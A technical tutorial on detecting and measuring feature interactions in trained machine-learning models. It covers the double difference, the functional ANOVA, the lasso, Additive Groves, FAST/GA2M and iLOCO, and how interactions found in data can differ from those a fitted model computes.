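# Finding the Feature Interactions a Trained Model Relies On

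## What a feature interaction is and how to measure one

A feature interaction occurs when how much a model's output changes with one input depends on the value of one or more other inputs. The inputs, or features, may be columns of a table (age, blood pressure), words in a sentence or patches of an image. Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, give the example of the phrase "not good". "Good" alone suggests a favourable film review and "not good" an unfavourable one, so no single score for "good" works in both. Many popular methods for explaining models assign one score to each feature, which leaves out the effects that features have only in combination.

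The idea is much older than machine learning. John Lawes and Joseph Gilbert used factorial experiments, which include every combination of treatments, in agricultural research at Rothamsted in England in the 1840s. Ronald Fisher argued in 1926 that only such designs yield information about interactions, since an experimenter who varies one factor at a time never sees the effect of changing two together. Fisher's two-way analysis of variance (ANOVA), published a year earlier, is used to test for an interaction between two factors by comparing differences among group means. Factorial experiments are easy to run on a trained model because anyone with access to it can request its output for any combination of inputs.

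### Interaction as a failure to add

Any trained model is a function $F$ that takes feature values $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and returns a number, such as a price, a risk or the score for one class. A feature's main effect is what it contributes regardless of the values of the other features. If $F$ is only a sum of main effects, $f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots$, it has no interactions, even if the individual functions are nonlinear.

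The usual formal definition allows for models in which some features interact and others do not. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, and Sorokina, Caruana and colleagues (2008), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions with Additive Groves of Trees*, both state it. Features $x_i$ and $x_j$ have no interaction in $F$ if $F$ is a sum of two functions, one without $x_i$ and one without $x_j$:

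$$F(x) = f_{\setminus i}(x_{\setminus i}) + f_{\setminus j}(x_{\setminus j})$$

Each of the two functions may use all the remaining features in any way. If no such split exists, $x_i$ and $x_j$ interact.

Sorokina and colleagues illustrate this with $F = \sin(x_1 + x_2) + x_1x_3$. The sine does not depend on $x_3$ and the product does not depend on $x_2$, so the formula is already the required sum for that pair, and $x_2$ and $x_3$ do not interact. Both interact with $x_1$, because neither $\sin(x_1 + x_2)$ nor $x_1x_3$ can be written as a sum of single-feature functions. Regression analysts usually write an interaction as a product term with a coefficient, but the sine term is an interaction that contains no product of features.

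Interaction also differs from correlation, which is a relation among the features themselves, with no reference to an output. A house-price model might add one amount for floor area and another for the number of rooms. Area and rooms rise together in almost any housing data, but they do not interact in this model, because an extra room adds the same amount to the predicted price whatever the floor area. Two independent coin tosses are uncorrelated, but they interact in a game that pays only when both land heads. *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (2020) notes that neither property implies the other. Sorokina and colleagues warn that some authors use "interaction" for correlation and similar dependencies.

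### The double difference

Suppose a model gives a patient a risk score of 10 with neither of two conditions, 15 with the first only, 13 with the second only and 30 with both. The first condition alone adds 5 and the second alone adds 3, so if the effects added, a patient with both would score 18. The model returns 30. The surplus is the interaction:

$$30 - 15 - 13 + 10 = 12$$

This is the double difference: the output with both features changed, minus the two outputs with only one feature changed, plus the output with neither changed. Every output includes the starting score of 10. Subtracting two outputs from the first removes that score twice, so adding the last output restores the extra 10.

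The result is the same whichever feature comes first. The first condition adds 5 points for a patient without the second and 17 for a patient with it. The second adds 3 points without the first and 15 with it. Both gaps are 12, so the number is no basis for calling one condition the cause and the other the modifier. Epidemiologists use the same quantity for risks, and *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* calls it the "interaction contrast". VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, compute it for lung cancer. The risk was 0.0011 for people with neither exposure, 0.0095 for smokers, 0.0067 for people exposed to asbestos and 0.0450 for people with both. The double difference is 0.0299, or about three more cases per hundred people than the two separate effects would produce.

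With features that take more than two values, one double difference can miss an interaction. A small table from Gao and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Interaction Scores*, has this problem:

| | $x_2 = 0$ | $x_2 = 1$ | Effect of raising $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 1$ | 100 | 120 | 20 |
| $x_1 = 2$ | 90 | 110 | 20 |
| $x_1 = 3$ | 70 | 130 | 60 |

The first two rows give a double difference of zero, and the first and third give 40. If the 130 were 90, the whole table would be additive. A real model also has other features, which must take some value while the two of interest change, and the double difference can depend on those values too. A single nonzero double difference proves that the function has an interaction. Proving that it has none requires showing that every double difference is zero. In practice people check only a sample, and choosing which values to use is a separate problem.

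For a smooth function, the double difference divided by the product of the two step sizes approaches the mixed second derivative $\partial^2 F / \partial x_i \partial x_j$ as the steps shrink to zero. This derivative is the rate at which the slope in one feature changes with the other. Friedman and Popescu say that two features interact if the average of the squared mixed derivative is greater than zero.

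### More than two features

The order of an interaction is the number of features in it, so a pair has order two. More generally, a set of $k$ features has an interaction of order $k$ if $F$ cannot be written as a sum of $k$ functions that each leave out at least one feature of the set.

Three features can interact in every pair without interacting as a trio. Sorokina and colleagues contrast $x_1x_2 + x_2x_3 + x_1x_3$, which has only the three pair interactions, with $x_1^{x_2 + x_3}$, which also has a three-way interaction. One can test for a three-way interaction by checking whether the double difference for two features changes with the third. In the sum of products, raising $x_1$ and $x_2$ from 0 to 1 gives a double difference of 1 whatever $x_3$ is. In the power function, raising $x_1$ from 1 to 2 and $x_2$ from 0 to 1 gives a double difference of 1 when $x_3$ is 0 and 2 when $x_3$ is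 1.

An interaction of order $k$ requires an interaction in every subset of $k-1$ of its features, and so on down to the pairs. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ do not interact, then $F$ is the sum of one function without $x_1$ and one without $x_2$. Adding a third function that is zero everywhere gives a sum that meets the condition for having no interaction among $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$. So if two features do not interact, no larger set that contains both of them can be an interaction.

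This rule matters because the number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of features in each one. Fifty features form 1,225 pairs, 19,600 triples and 230,300 sets of four. Sorokina and colleagues, who credit the rule to earlier work by Giles Hooker, use it to test only the triples whose three pairs all interact.

### The scale of the output

Two features can interact in a model's output but not in the logarithm of that output. For example, if $F = x_1x_2$ and both features are positive, then $\log F = \log x_1 + \log x_2$, which is additive. The risk score above still has an interaction on the log scale, because multiplying the separate effects would give $10 \times 1.5 \times 1.3 = 19.5$, but the model returns 30.

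In the lung cancer data, the sign of the interaction depends on the scale. Smoking multiplies the risk by 8.6 and asbestos by 6.1, which together would make a factor of about 52, but the factor for people with both exposures is 40.9. The joint effect is therefore more than the sum of the separate effects but less than their product. VanderWeele and Knol also construct cases in which the interaction is absent on one scale. If the risk is 0.02 with neither factor, 0.04 with the first, 0.05 with the second and 0.10 with both, the risks multiply exactly but have a double difference of 0.03. If 0.04 is replaced with 0.07, the risks add exactly but no longer multiply. Whenever both factors have some effect, an interaction must appear on at least one of these two scales, so VanderWeele and Knol find it fairly uninteresting to report only that there is an interaction "on some scale".

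The right scale depends on the purpose. Suppose a drug raises the chance of a cure from 0.02 to 0.05 in one genetic group and from 0.04 to 0.10 in another. A hundred doses would cure three more people in the first group and six more in the second. Someone allocating scarce doses needs to know that the second group benefits more, which the ratio doesn't show because it is 2.5 in both groups.

Whether a classifier's features interact can depend on whether its output is measured in log-odds or probability. Many classifiers compute a score in log-odds (the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is a probability) and then convert it to a probability. Suppose the log-odds are −2 when neither of two features is present, and each feature adds exactly 1, so there is no interaction in log-odds. The probabilities are about 0.12, 0.27, 0.27 and 0.50, and their double difference is 0.08. *Linear Model and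 Extensions* (2024) notes that in logistic regression, a product coefficient of zero does not make the interaction in probability zero. *Evaluating individualized treatment effect predictions* (2022) notes the converse, that an effect that is constant in probability varies in log-odds. A list of a classifier's interactions is therefore hard to interpret unless it states which output was used.

No such conversion can remove an interaction that reverses the direction of a feature's effect. Suppose "good" raises a sentiment score in one sentence but lowers it after "not". It will still do both after any transformation that keeps higher scores higher, whereas in an additive function "good" would always move the score in the same direction.

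### Splitting a function by order

The double difference compares four outputs. The functional ANOVA decomposition splits the whole function into parts, one for each set of features. For $d$ features, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, write it as

$$F(x) = f_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j) + \dots + f_{1 \dots d}(x_1, \dots, x_d)$$

Here $f_0$ is the average output, each $f_i$ is a main effect, and each $f_{ij}$ is what a pair of features contributes beyond $f_0$ and their two main effects. Further terms cover triples and larger sets, up to one term for all $d$ features.

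The formula alone does not determine the terms, because one can move an amount from a pair term into a main effect without changing any prediction. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) shows four such versions of a single function of two yes-or-no features. Their interactions look different and even contradictory, but their outputs are identical. The functional ANOVA removes this freedom by requiring every interaction and main effect to average to zero across each of its features, weighted by a stated distribution of the data. With all four kinds of patient equally common, the risk score splits as follows.

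| Patient | Score | Constant | First condition | Second condition | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 17 | −5.5 | −4.5 | +3 |
| First only | 15 | 17 | +5.5 | −4.5 | −3 |
| Second only | 13 | 17 | −5.5 | +4.5 | −3 |
| Both | 30 | 17 | +5.5 | +4.5 | +3 |

The main effect of the first condition is now a gap of 11 points, up from 5 in the earlier calculation, because it averages over patients with and without the second condition. A different mix of patients would change the entries in every column except the score, but the double difference of the last column would still be 12.

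Averaging can also hide an interaction between two features. Suppose three independent features are each −1 or +1 with equal probability, and $F = x_1x_2x_3$. Every pair term is zero, because the joint effect of $x_1$ and $x_2$ when $x_3$ is +1 cancels their joint effect when $x_3$ is −1. But all three pairs interact by the non-additive definition. The subset rule holds for that definition but doesn't guarantee anything about the size of the pair terms, so a search that drops pairs with small terms would never reach this triple.

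Correlated features complicate the split further. Ferrere and colleagues explain that when features are independent, the terms are uncorrelated with one another and an explicit formula gives each of them. That formula no longer isolates the interactions when features are dependent, although a unique decomposition still exists under mild conditions. In their experiments, main effects and pairs were often enough to capture most of the variance in a model's output, which partly justifies the field's focus on pairs.

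### The world, the data and the learned function

All of this applies to any function, and people care about two. One is the true relation in the world, the average outcome for each combination of feature values, which nobody observes directly. The other is the function a model has learned from a finite dataset. *SAILS* (2026) uses separate symbols for the unknown distribution, the rows drawn from it and the fitted model, and these are worth distinguishing in ordinary language too.

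A hospital's records might contain hundreds of patients with one of the two conditions and nobody with both. The data then supply only three of the four numbers in the double difference. The model still produces the fourth, so its interaction of 12 is a fact about the model and may not be true of patients. Friedman and Popescu caution that even a highly accurate model can contain substantial interactions that the true relation lacks. Gao and Sun expect almost every pair of features to interact at least slightly in a fitted model, even one trained on data with no interactions, because training picks up noise along with the signal. For a trained model, it is therefore usually more useful to ask how large an interaction is than whether it exists.

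Detecting interactions from data means looking for them in the relation between features and outcomes, often by fitting new models and comparing them. Extracting interactions from a model means looking for them in what a single trained model computes, whether or not they exist in the world.

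## Finding interactions by fitting models to data

To detect interactions from data, an analyst fits one or more new models to the features and outcomes, without using the trained model, and checks whether letting two features combine improves the predictions. Methods differ mainly in how they allow or prevent this combination, and that choice largely determines how much computation each method needs and which interactions it misses.

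### Product terms and the lasso

The simplest procedure adds a product for every pair of features to a linear regression:

$$\hat{y} = b + \sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\, x_i x_j$$

If $w_{ij}$ is not zero, the slope in $x_i$ depends on $x_j$. Because of noise, ordinary regression gives almost every product a nonzero coefficient. The lasso adds a penalty on the total size of the coefficients, which sets the coefficients of unhelpful terms to exactly zero, and the analyst reads off the products that remain. The method is fast because one fit covers all the pairs. But Tsang and colleagues point out that the analyst must specify every term beforehand. Fifty features need 1,225 products for the pairs alone, and if interactions of every order are included, the number of terms doubles with each added feature.

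The lasso also finds only the forms of interaction that the analyst included in the model. Suppose the outcome is $x_1^2x_2^2$ and both features are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The effect of $x_1$ depends on $x_2$, but for any given outcome the product $x_1x_2$ is negative as often as it is positive, so its best coefficient is zero and the lasso drops it.

*Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (2017) measures how much this matters, using ten synthetic functions whose interacting pairs are known. The score is the chance that a method ranks a random interacting pair above a random non-interacting one, so guessing scores 0.5. A version of the lasso designed for interactions averaged 0.698, and two-way ANOVA, which also relies on product terms, averaged 0.721. The lasso scored a perfect 1.00 on one function, the field's usual test case, but only 0.556 and 0.571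 on two others. A good result on the usual function is therefore weak evidence that a method will find interactions of other shapes.

### Additive Groves

Sorokina and colleagues avoid specifying a form. Their method, Additive Groves, compares a model that may combine two features with one that may not:

1. Fit an unrestricted ensemble of regression trees, $F$, to the training rows.
2. Fit a second ensemble, $R_{ij}$, to the same rows, without letting it combine $x_i$ and $x_j$.
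3. Measure the error of both on rows that neither has seen. The measure is root mean squared error divided by the standard deviation of the outcome (stRMSE), which makes datasets comparable.
4. Take the gap, $I_{ij} = \text{stRMSE}(R_{ij}) - \text{stRMSE}(F)$.
5. Refit $F$ ten times with different random seeds. Count the gap as an interaction if it exceeds three standard deviations of the error across those fits.

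The paper prints the formula with the two errors in the opposite order, which would make the gap negative for a real interaction and contradict the paper's own threshold. *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (Lou, Caruana and colleagues, 2013) prints them in the order given here.

The second step is the difficult one. If two features don't interact, the restricted model must be as accurate as the unrestricted one, and most kinds of model don't meet this requirement. A regression tree splits the rows by one feature at a time and predicts an average at the end of each branch. Two features can interact in a tree only if they share a branch, so the obvious restriction is to forbid splits on $x_j$ on any branch that has already used $x_i$.

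Suppose the outcome is $10A + 5B$, with no interaction, where $A$ and $B$ are yes-or-no features and all four combinations are equally common. The tree splits on $A$ first because $A$ matters more, and the restriction then rules out $B$ everywhere. The tree can predict only 2.5 or 12.5, so it misses every row by 2.5, while an unrestricted tree is exact. This difference in error looks like an interaction. Averaging many such trees, each fitted to a resample of the rows (bagging), hardly helps, since most of them still split on $A$ first. Adding trees together does help, because one tree can use $A$ and a second can use $B$ to predict the first tree's remaining error.

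A Grove is a sum of this kind. The algorithm retrains each tree in turn on the errors left by the others, starting with very small trees and gradually enlarging them. The final model averages 100 Groves, each fitted to a different resample of the data. To impose the restriction, the algorithm grows every tree twice, once without $x_i$ and once without $x_j$, and keeps whichever version predicts better on the rows outside the resample. To test for a three-way interaction, it grows three versions of each tree.

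Sorokina and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 training rows from the function that later became the usual test case:

$$F(x) = \pi^{x_1x_2}\sqrt{2x_3} - x_2x_7 - \frac{x_9\sqrt{x_7}}{x_{10}\sqrt{x_8}} + \log(x_3+x_5) - \arcsin x_4$$

One of the ten variables, $x_6$, does not appear in the formula. A preliminary selection step dropped $x_6$ and $x_8$, which hardly affects the outcome. That left 28 pairs, of which eight interact. The method found six of the eight, one of them only just above the threshold, and reported no false pairs. It missed $(x_3, x_5)$ and $(x_7, x_{10})$. $x_5$ and $x_{10}$ vary only between 0.6 and 1, so their interactions barely change the outcome. Only one trio, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, had all three of its pairs above the threshold, and a separate test correctly found a three-way interaction among them.

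In the results on real data, year interacted with latitude and longitude in records of House Finch sightings. One would not normally expect the effect of location to change much from year to year, but during the decade the records cover, an eye disease was spreading slowly through the birds and reached different regions at different times.

Sorokina, Caruana and colleagues (2009) later had to deal with the problem of scale in *Detecting and Interpreting Variable Interactions in Observational Ornithology Data*. Ecologists usually analyse the logarithm of bird counts, but a search on the logarithms would find interactions in the logarithm rather than in the counts themselves. The researchers therefore kept the original counts and divided each prediction error by the observed count plus one. This roughly reproduces the errors of a logarithmic analysis while keeping the additive structure of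 the counts.

Additive Groves is slow because it trains a separate restricted ensemble for every pair of features. One run on 10,000 rows of the ten-variable function took Lou and colleagues almost a week.

### FAST and GA2M

Lou and colleagues wanted a model that people could understand. A generalized additive model (GAM) predicts with a sum of single-feature functions, each of which people can plot on one graph, but it has no interactions. Their GA2M adds functions of selected pairs of features, which readers can view as heat maps. To select the pairs, they needed a method that used much less computation than Additive Groves, so they developed FAST.

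The procedure first fits the main effects as well as possible and keeps the residuals, the differences between the outcomes and the main effects' predictions. For each pair of features, it then places one cut on each feature, dividing the rows into four quadrants, and predicts the average residual in each quadrant. It tries every position for the two cuts and scores the pair by how much the best four-quadrant predictor reduces the squared error.

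The risk scores from the previous section show why this isolates an interaction. When all four kinds of patient are equally common, the best main effects leave residuals of +3, −3, −3 and +3. Splitting the patients by either condition alone gives an average residual of zero on both sides, so a single cut doesn't reduce the squared error. Splitting them into four quadrants reduces it from 9 per patient to zero. A pattern that changes sign several times across a feature's range would score lower, since positive and negative residuals would partly cancel within each quadrant.

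FAST saves time by storing totals that it can reuse. It sorts each feature's values into a few bins (eight in the accuracy experiments) and passes over the rows once for each pair of features, recording the number of rows and the sum of the residuals in every combination of bins. It then uses running totals of these to compute the four averages for any two cuts without going through the rows again.

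On 10,000 rows of the ten-variable function, Additive Groves and an ANOVA test both ranked all 11 interacting pairs at the top. FAST ranked ten of them at the top and placed the eleventh, $(x_8, x_{10})$, below a pair that does not interact. It took about 10 seconds, mostly to fit the main effects. FAST needs far more data when there are many features. With 10 features and a million rows, it ranked every interacting pair above all the others in most trials, but with 100 features, and so 4,950 pairs, its ranking was reasonably good only with about a million rows or more.

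Lou and colleagues also checked whether the added pairs improve predictions on ten real datasets. Relative to a GAM, GA2M reduced the average error by 16% on the regression tasks and 19% on the classification tasks. Random forests, which can use interactions of any order, reduced it by 17% and 21%. On the larger datasets, Lou and colleagues tried adding pairs at random. Four of the results follow, measured by root mean squared error for Pole and percentage of errors for the rest.

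| Dataset | Main effects only | With random pairs | With FAST's pairs | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole | 21.62 | 11.37 | 10.59 | 11.38 |
| Gisette | 3.95 | 3.53 | 2.91 | 3.25 |
| Spambase | 5.09 | 5.04 | 4.78 | 4.76 |
| Physics | 28.83 | 28.82 | 28.20 | 28.48 |

The large improvement on Pole shows that adding pairs helps, but not that FAST ranks them well. Each model received 1,000 pairs, and Pole has fewer than 1,200, so a random choice included most of the useful ones. Gisette is a harder test of the ranking because it has about 5,000 features and over 12 million pairs. FAST's pairs did better than random ones there, although results varied by about half a percentage point between runs. On Physics, adding random pairs gave almost no improvement, and FAST's advantage was larger than the variation between runs.

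The current form of GA2M is the explainable boosting machine, in the InterpretML software library. It fits the main effects by boosting, which builds each function from many small corrections, and then uses FAST to choose the pairs. InterpretML's *Hyperparameters* lists defaults of three pairs per feature for classification and five for regression. With 50 features, that means 150 or 250 of the 1,225 pairs. InterpretML's documentation recommends choosing the number by how much a person can read, and notes that regression models often predict best with 25 to 50 pairs per feature. With 50 features, even 25 per feature would include every pair. A pair therefore appears in one of these models because it ranked high enough for a chosen quota, not because it passed a test.

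Using the data to set the quota doesn't solve this. Gao and Sun generated 20,000 rows with 50 features and only three interacting pairs. They ranked the pairs with FAST and kept the number that gave the best predictions on held-out rows, up to a limit of 20. The procedure kept 20 pairs in every run, 17 of them false. Most of the false pairs contained a feature with a main effect, and the extra term improved the fit of that main effect's curve.

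### Near-copies of a feature

Correlation among features can hide an interaction. Suppose $x_i$ and $x_j$ interact, and the data also contain $x_k$, which is almost identical to $x_j$. To test $x_i$ and $x_j$, Additive Groves fits a model that is not allowed to combine them. That model combines $x_i$ with $x_k$ instead, so its error hardly changes. The test of $x_i$ and $x_k$ fails in the same way, because the model can use $x_j$ instead. Both gaps in error are near zero, so the method reports no interaction for either pair.

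Sorokina and colleagues address this by removing features before testing for interactions. Backward elimination drops one feature at a time and refits the model. If the error rises by no more than three standard deviations, the feature stays out. When the process ends, every remaining feature contributes something that the others can't replace. The increase in error from dropping a feature $x_i$ also limits how large an interaction effect the method can detect, because forbidding one of the feature's interactions shouldn't raise the error by more than dropping the feature entirely.

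The order in which the algorithm tries two near-copies determines which one survives elimination, so an analyst interested in a particular feature has to protect it from removal. The 2009 bird data had more than 700 features, and the best models predicted only 2% to 5% better than the average count. After elimination, the most informative species had eight features left and some had one or two. Eight features form 28 pairs, compared with more than 240,000 in the original data.

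The resulting list describes only the features that were kept. A trained model that received both near-copies may combine $x_i$ with either one, or partly with each, and the list does not show which.

FAST has the opposite problem. It examines each pair separately, so a pair can score highly just because one of its features is correlated with a feature that does interact. Lou and colleagues set the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_6$ to 0.95, although $x_6$ plays no part in the ten-variable function. Because $x_1$ and $x_2$ interact, $(x_2, x_6)$ entered FAST's top 20. Its weight fell quickly once the final model fitted all 20 pairs together, since $(x_1, x_2)$ explained the same residuals better. This correction works only if the true pair is among the candidates.

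### Leaving features out: iLOCO

A newer group of methods removes whole features and leaves the model's internal structure alone. Little, Zheng and Allen (2025), in *iLOCO*, start from leave-one-covariate-out importance. For feature $j$ this is $\Delta_j$, the rise in prediction error after refitting the model without $j$. With $\Delta_{jk}$ for the rise after removing both features, the interaction score is

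$$\text{iLOCO}_{jk} = \Delta_j + \Delta_k - \Delta_{jk}$$

If the two features contribute separately, the loss from removing both is the sum of the losses from removing each one, and the score is zero. If they are useful only together, removing either one destroys their value, so removing the second adds no further loss. In the following cases, each feature is −1 or +1 with equal probability, performance is measured by squared error, and the full model predicts perfectly.

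| Outcome | $\Delta_1$ | $\Delta_2$ | $\Delta_{12}$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2$, independent | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| $x_1x_2$, independent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $x_1x_2x_3$, independent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $x_1 + x_2$, identical copies | 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

Little and colleagues present the negative score in the last row as a benefit, because it reveals an important correlated pair whose features each look useless when removed alone. The negative score also means that the effects of correlation and interaction can cancel if a pair has both.

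In the third row, a pair gets its score from an interaction that needs a third feature. Little and colleagues treat such a pair as having no interaction. Yet in their simulation of a three-way product, one version of the method ranked one of the trio's pairs first about a quarter of the time. They suspect that splitting the data made the results unstable. Judging from the table, another reason may be that all three pairs inside the trio score about equally, and one of them has to come first.

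There are two ways to compute the score. The data-splitting version trains on half the rows and evaluates on the rest. It needs one model with all the features and another for each feature or pair removed, which comes to 1,276 models for fifty features. The other version trains thousands of small models on "minipatches", which are random subsets of the rows and features. To estimate the error without $j$ and $k$, it averages the small models trained without either. With 10,000 rows and 500 features, the minipatch version took about three minutes, compared with an hour and a half for data splitting. However, it works only for a model built from minipatches, so it can't score a model already trained another way.

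Both versions provide a confidence interval, which Additive Groves and FAST lack. Each evaluation row gives an estimate of the score, and the spread of these estimates sets the interval's width. In simulations with enough data, the 90% intervals contained the target at least about 90% of the time.

That target is a difference between the errors of fitted models, and it can be nonzero even when the underlying function has no interaction. Gao and Sun, who propose a competing method based on replication, ran iLOCO on their data with three interacting pairs among 1,225. The data-splitting version returned an average of 399 pairs, including all three true ones. Most of the false pairs joined two features that had no effect on the outcome. Four separately trained models differ slightly by chance, and with thousands of evaluation rows even a tiny difference is statistically significant. The minipatch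 version returned false pairs in every run on purely additive data. Removing a feature changes how often the others appear in the remaining minipatches, and this alone shifts the error.

An older test estimates how large an interaction score would be if there were no interactions. Friedman and Popescu designed it for their H-statistic, which measures interaction in a model's predictions. The analyst fits an additive model, repeatedly simulates outcomes from it and refits the full model to them, then compares the real score with the scores from the refits. The number of refits limits how strong the evidence can be. After 100 refits, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101. Gao and Sun calculate that retaining three of 1,225 pairs, with their correction for testing that many, would take about 63,000 refits, or five days of computing for a model that trains in seven seconds.

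### Combinations with no rows

All these methods score a pair by how much it helps predict recorded outcomes. Sorokina and colleagues consider this an advantage, because methods that examine a fitted model can report interactions from regions where data are scarce. In their bird study, a graph of the unrestricted model's predictions for Western Meadowlarks showed a strong interaction between roads and cultivated land. But the restricted model predicted just as well, with a gap of −0.00009 against a threshold of 0.0005, so they concluded that the data contained no such interaction.

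The same property is a limitation for someone who has to describe a particular trained model. Suppose the three groups in the earlier hospital example, where no patient has both conditions, have average risk scores of 10, 15 and 13. The product of the two conditions is zero in every row, so the lasso drops it. An additive model fits all three groups exactly, so Additive Groves has no gap to detect and FAST has no residuals to fit.

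If the groups are equally common, iLOCO gives a score of about 1.4, but this score comes from the negative correlation between the conditions. The same may have happened in Little and colleagues' analysis of car ratings, where one of the strongest interactions was between the columns "4 doors" and "5+ doors". No car can be in both categories, so the data can't show how the two together would affect the rating.

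A trained model that returns 30 for a patient with both conditions has an interaction of 12, and one that returns 18 has none. Both models can match every patient on record, so we can tell them apart only by computing each model's prediction for a patient with both conditions.

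## Why a trained model and its data can give different answers

Suppose two yes-or-no features never occur together in the data, and the outcome is 0 when both are absent and 1 when either one is present. At least three simple models fit this data perfectly. One adds the two features, another returns 1 if at least one feature is present (OR), and a third returns 1 if exactly one is present (exclusive-or).

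| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Outcome in the data | Sum | OR | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | no rows | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Double difference | | unknown | 0 | −1 | −2 |

In the sum, each feature adds 1 regardless of the other. In the OR, a second feature adds nothing once the first is present, and in the exclusive-or it cancels the first. All three models have the form $x_1 + x_2 - c\,x_1x_2$, with $c$ equal to 0, 1 and 2 respectively. The product $x_1x_2$ is zero in every row, so any other value of $c$ would fit just as well.

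More rows of the same three kinds would not show how the model combines the two features, and neither would a held-out test set drawn from them. As with the hospital records, a refitting test would find no interaction. But anyone with access to the trained model can find out by querying it once with both features present.

The learning algorithm and the input columns determine which of the three functions a model computes. Linear regression on the two columns produces the sum. A decision tree produces the OR. It splits on one feature, and because every row with that feature has an outcome of 1, it predicts 1 for those rows without using the other feature. Linear regression on a single column that records whether the two features differ produces the exclusive-or.

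### Four routes to a list of interactions

In their survey, Tsang and colleagues note that most methods have historically aimed to find interactions in data, often by examining a trained model as a stand-in for the data. This makes it easy to report a fact about a model as a fact about the world, or the reverse. At least four procedures produce a list of interactions, and they answer different questions. The last column of the table gives each procedure's result when the trained model computes exclusive-or.

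| Route | What the analyst does | Question it answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refitting | Fits models to the outcomes with and without the interaction | Does combining these features improve predictions on data like these? | No interaction |
| Reading a new model | Fits one new model to the outcomes and examines it | What does the new model combine? | 0 for a linear regression, −1 for a decision tree |
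| Reading the existing model | Queries the trained model, or examines its derivatives or weights | What does the trained model combine? | −2 |
| Fitting a surrogate | Fits a simpler model to the trained model's outputs and examines the simpler model | What does the surrogate combine, on the inputs used to fit it? | −2, if those inputs include (1,1) |

The same tools work on a new model and the existing one, so it is easy to confuse analyzing one with analyzing the other. Friedman and Popescu's H-statistic, for example, works on any model that returns predictions. Suppose a hospital uses the exclusive-or, and an analyst who can't get access to it trains a decision tree on the same records. The tree is exactly as accurate as the hospital's model. The analyst correctly finds an interaction of −1 in the tree, but that number is wrong for the hospital's model.

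A surrogate also involves training a new model, but its targets are the existing model's outputs. Tsang, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Interaction Interpretability*, used this route on models that predict whether a person will click on an advertisement. Their procedure starts from a single input and has four steps:

1. Make several thousand variants of the input by switching random sets of features "off". For a numerical feature, "off" means its average value, and for a category it means a vector of zeros.
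2. Request the existing model's prediction for each variant.
3. Train a small neural network to reproduce those predictions.
4. Look for features that have large weights into the same unit of the small network.

This avoids the problem of near-copies, because the procedure switches columns off independently. Even two columns that are almost identical in the original data are uncorrelated in the surrogate's training data. The variants are essential because, in the three-model example, the model's outputs on the recorded rows equal the outcomes, so a surrogate fitted only to those outputs could just as well be the sum.

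Tsang and colleagues then repeated the procedure on 1,000 inputs and counted how often each interaction appeared. They added the most frequent interactions to a second click-prediction model, with one new feature for each combination of values. Many combinations never occurred in the training data, so Tsang and colleagues left them out. The first model still returns an output for such a combination, but the second has no outcomes from which to learn its effect.

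A model can also lack an interaction that exists in the world. A linear regression with no product terms has no interactions, whatever its training data. A refitting test on the same data might find a strong interaction. That would be a good reason to replace the regression, but the interaction would not belong on a list of those the regression relies on.

### The objection from scarce data

Sorokina and colleagues warn that fitted models can show spurious interactions where data are scarce. They support this with an experiment on the function $x_1^3 + x_2^3$, which has no interaction. In one dataset, both features were spread evenly between −10 and 10. They made a second dataset by deleting every row in which both features were positive. They fitted a rule-based model to each dataset and estimated the interaction with Friedman and Popescu's method. The estimate was 0.0243 for the full dataset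 and 0.0824 for the one with deleted rows.

The empty quadrant affects the estimate because the method averages predictions over artificial combinations of $x_1$ and $x_2$. To find the average prediction at $x_1 = 5$, it sets $x_1$ to 5 in every row of the data and keeps each row's $x_2$. Some of those $x_2$ values are positive, so the average includes predictions in the quadrant where the model had no training rows.

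Friedman and Popescu's comparison with simulated outcomes should correct for this. Sorokina and colleagues tried it on five datasets generated without noise from $x_1^2 + x_2^2$. The procedure still indicated an interaction in three of them, while Additive Groves correctly found none in any of these cases. Lou and colleagues make the same objection.

The objection is correct about claims concerning the world, but the estimates do describe the fitted models accurately in one respect. Friedman and Popescu's statistic is exactly zero for any additive function, wherever the rows lie. An estimate of 0.0824 therefore means that the fitted model is not additive, although the function that generated the data, $x_1^3 + x_2^3$, is. The interaction is spurious as a description of that function, but it affects what the fitted model returns for two positive values.

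### Inputs that never arrive

A weakness of this reply is that the model's output for two positive values may not matter if no one will ever give it that input. Whether it matters depends on why the combination is missing from the data.

Some combinations are impossible. In the car data, for example, the "4 doors" and "5+ doors" columns are one column with three values: four doors, five or more, and neither. The sum, the OR and the exclusive-or return the same outputs for all three values, so once the analyst recodes the columns this way, the models are the same function and there is no interaction. An interaction that depends entirely on an impossible combination is a product of how someone coded the data, and an analyst can leave it off the list. The analyst should first check that the software also prevents the combination, since a faulty form or a bad merge of two databases can put a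 car in both categories.

Other combinations are rare. Suppose one patient in 10,000 has both conditions from the earlier risk example, and a model without the interaction gives these patients a score of 18 instead of 30. If the model's root mean squared error is otherwise 5 points, these mistakes raise it to about 5.001. A test based on average error would almost certainly miss the interaction, even though it adds 12 points to the score of each patient with both conditions.

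Some combinations are also absent from the data but could appear later. A hospital may begin to accept patients from a clinic that treats the second condition, or a loan applicant may discover an unusual set of answers that gets a better score. The double difference then helps to predict what the model will do when the population changes. The three models above would give the first person with both features scores of 2, 1 and 0.

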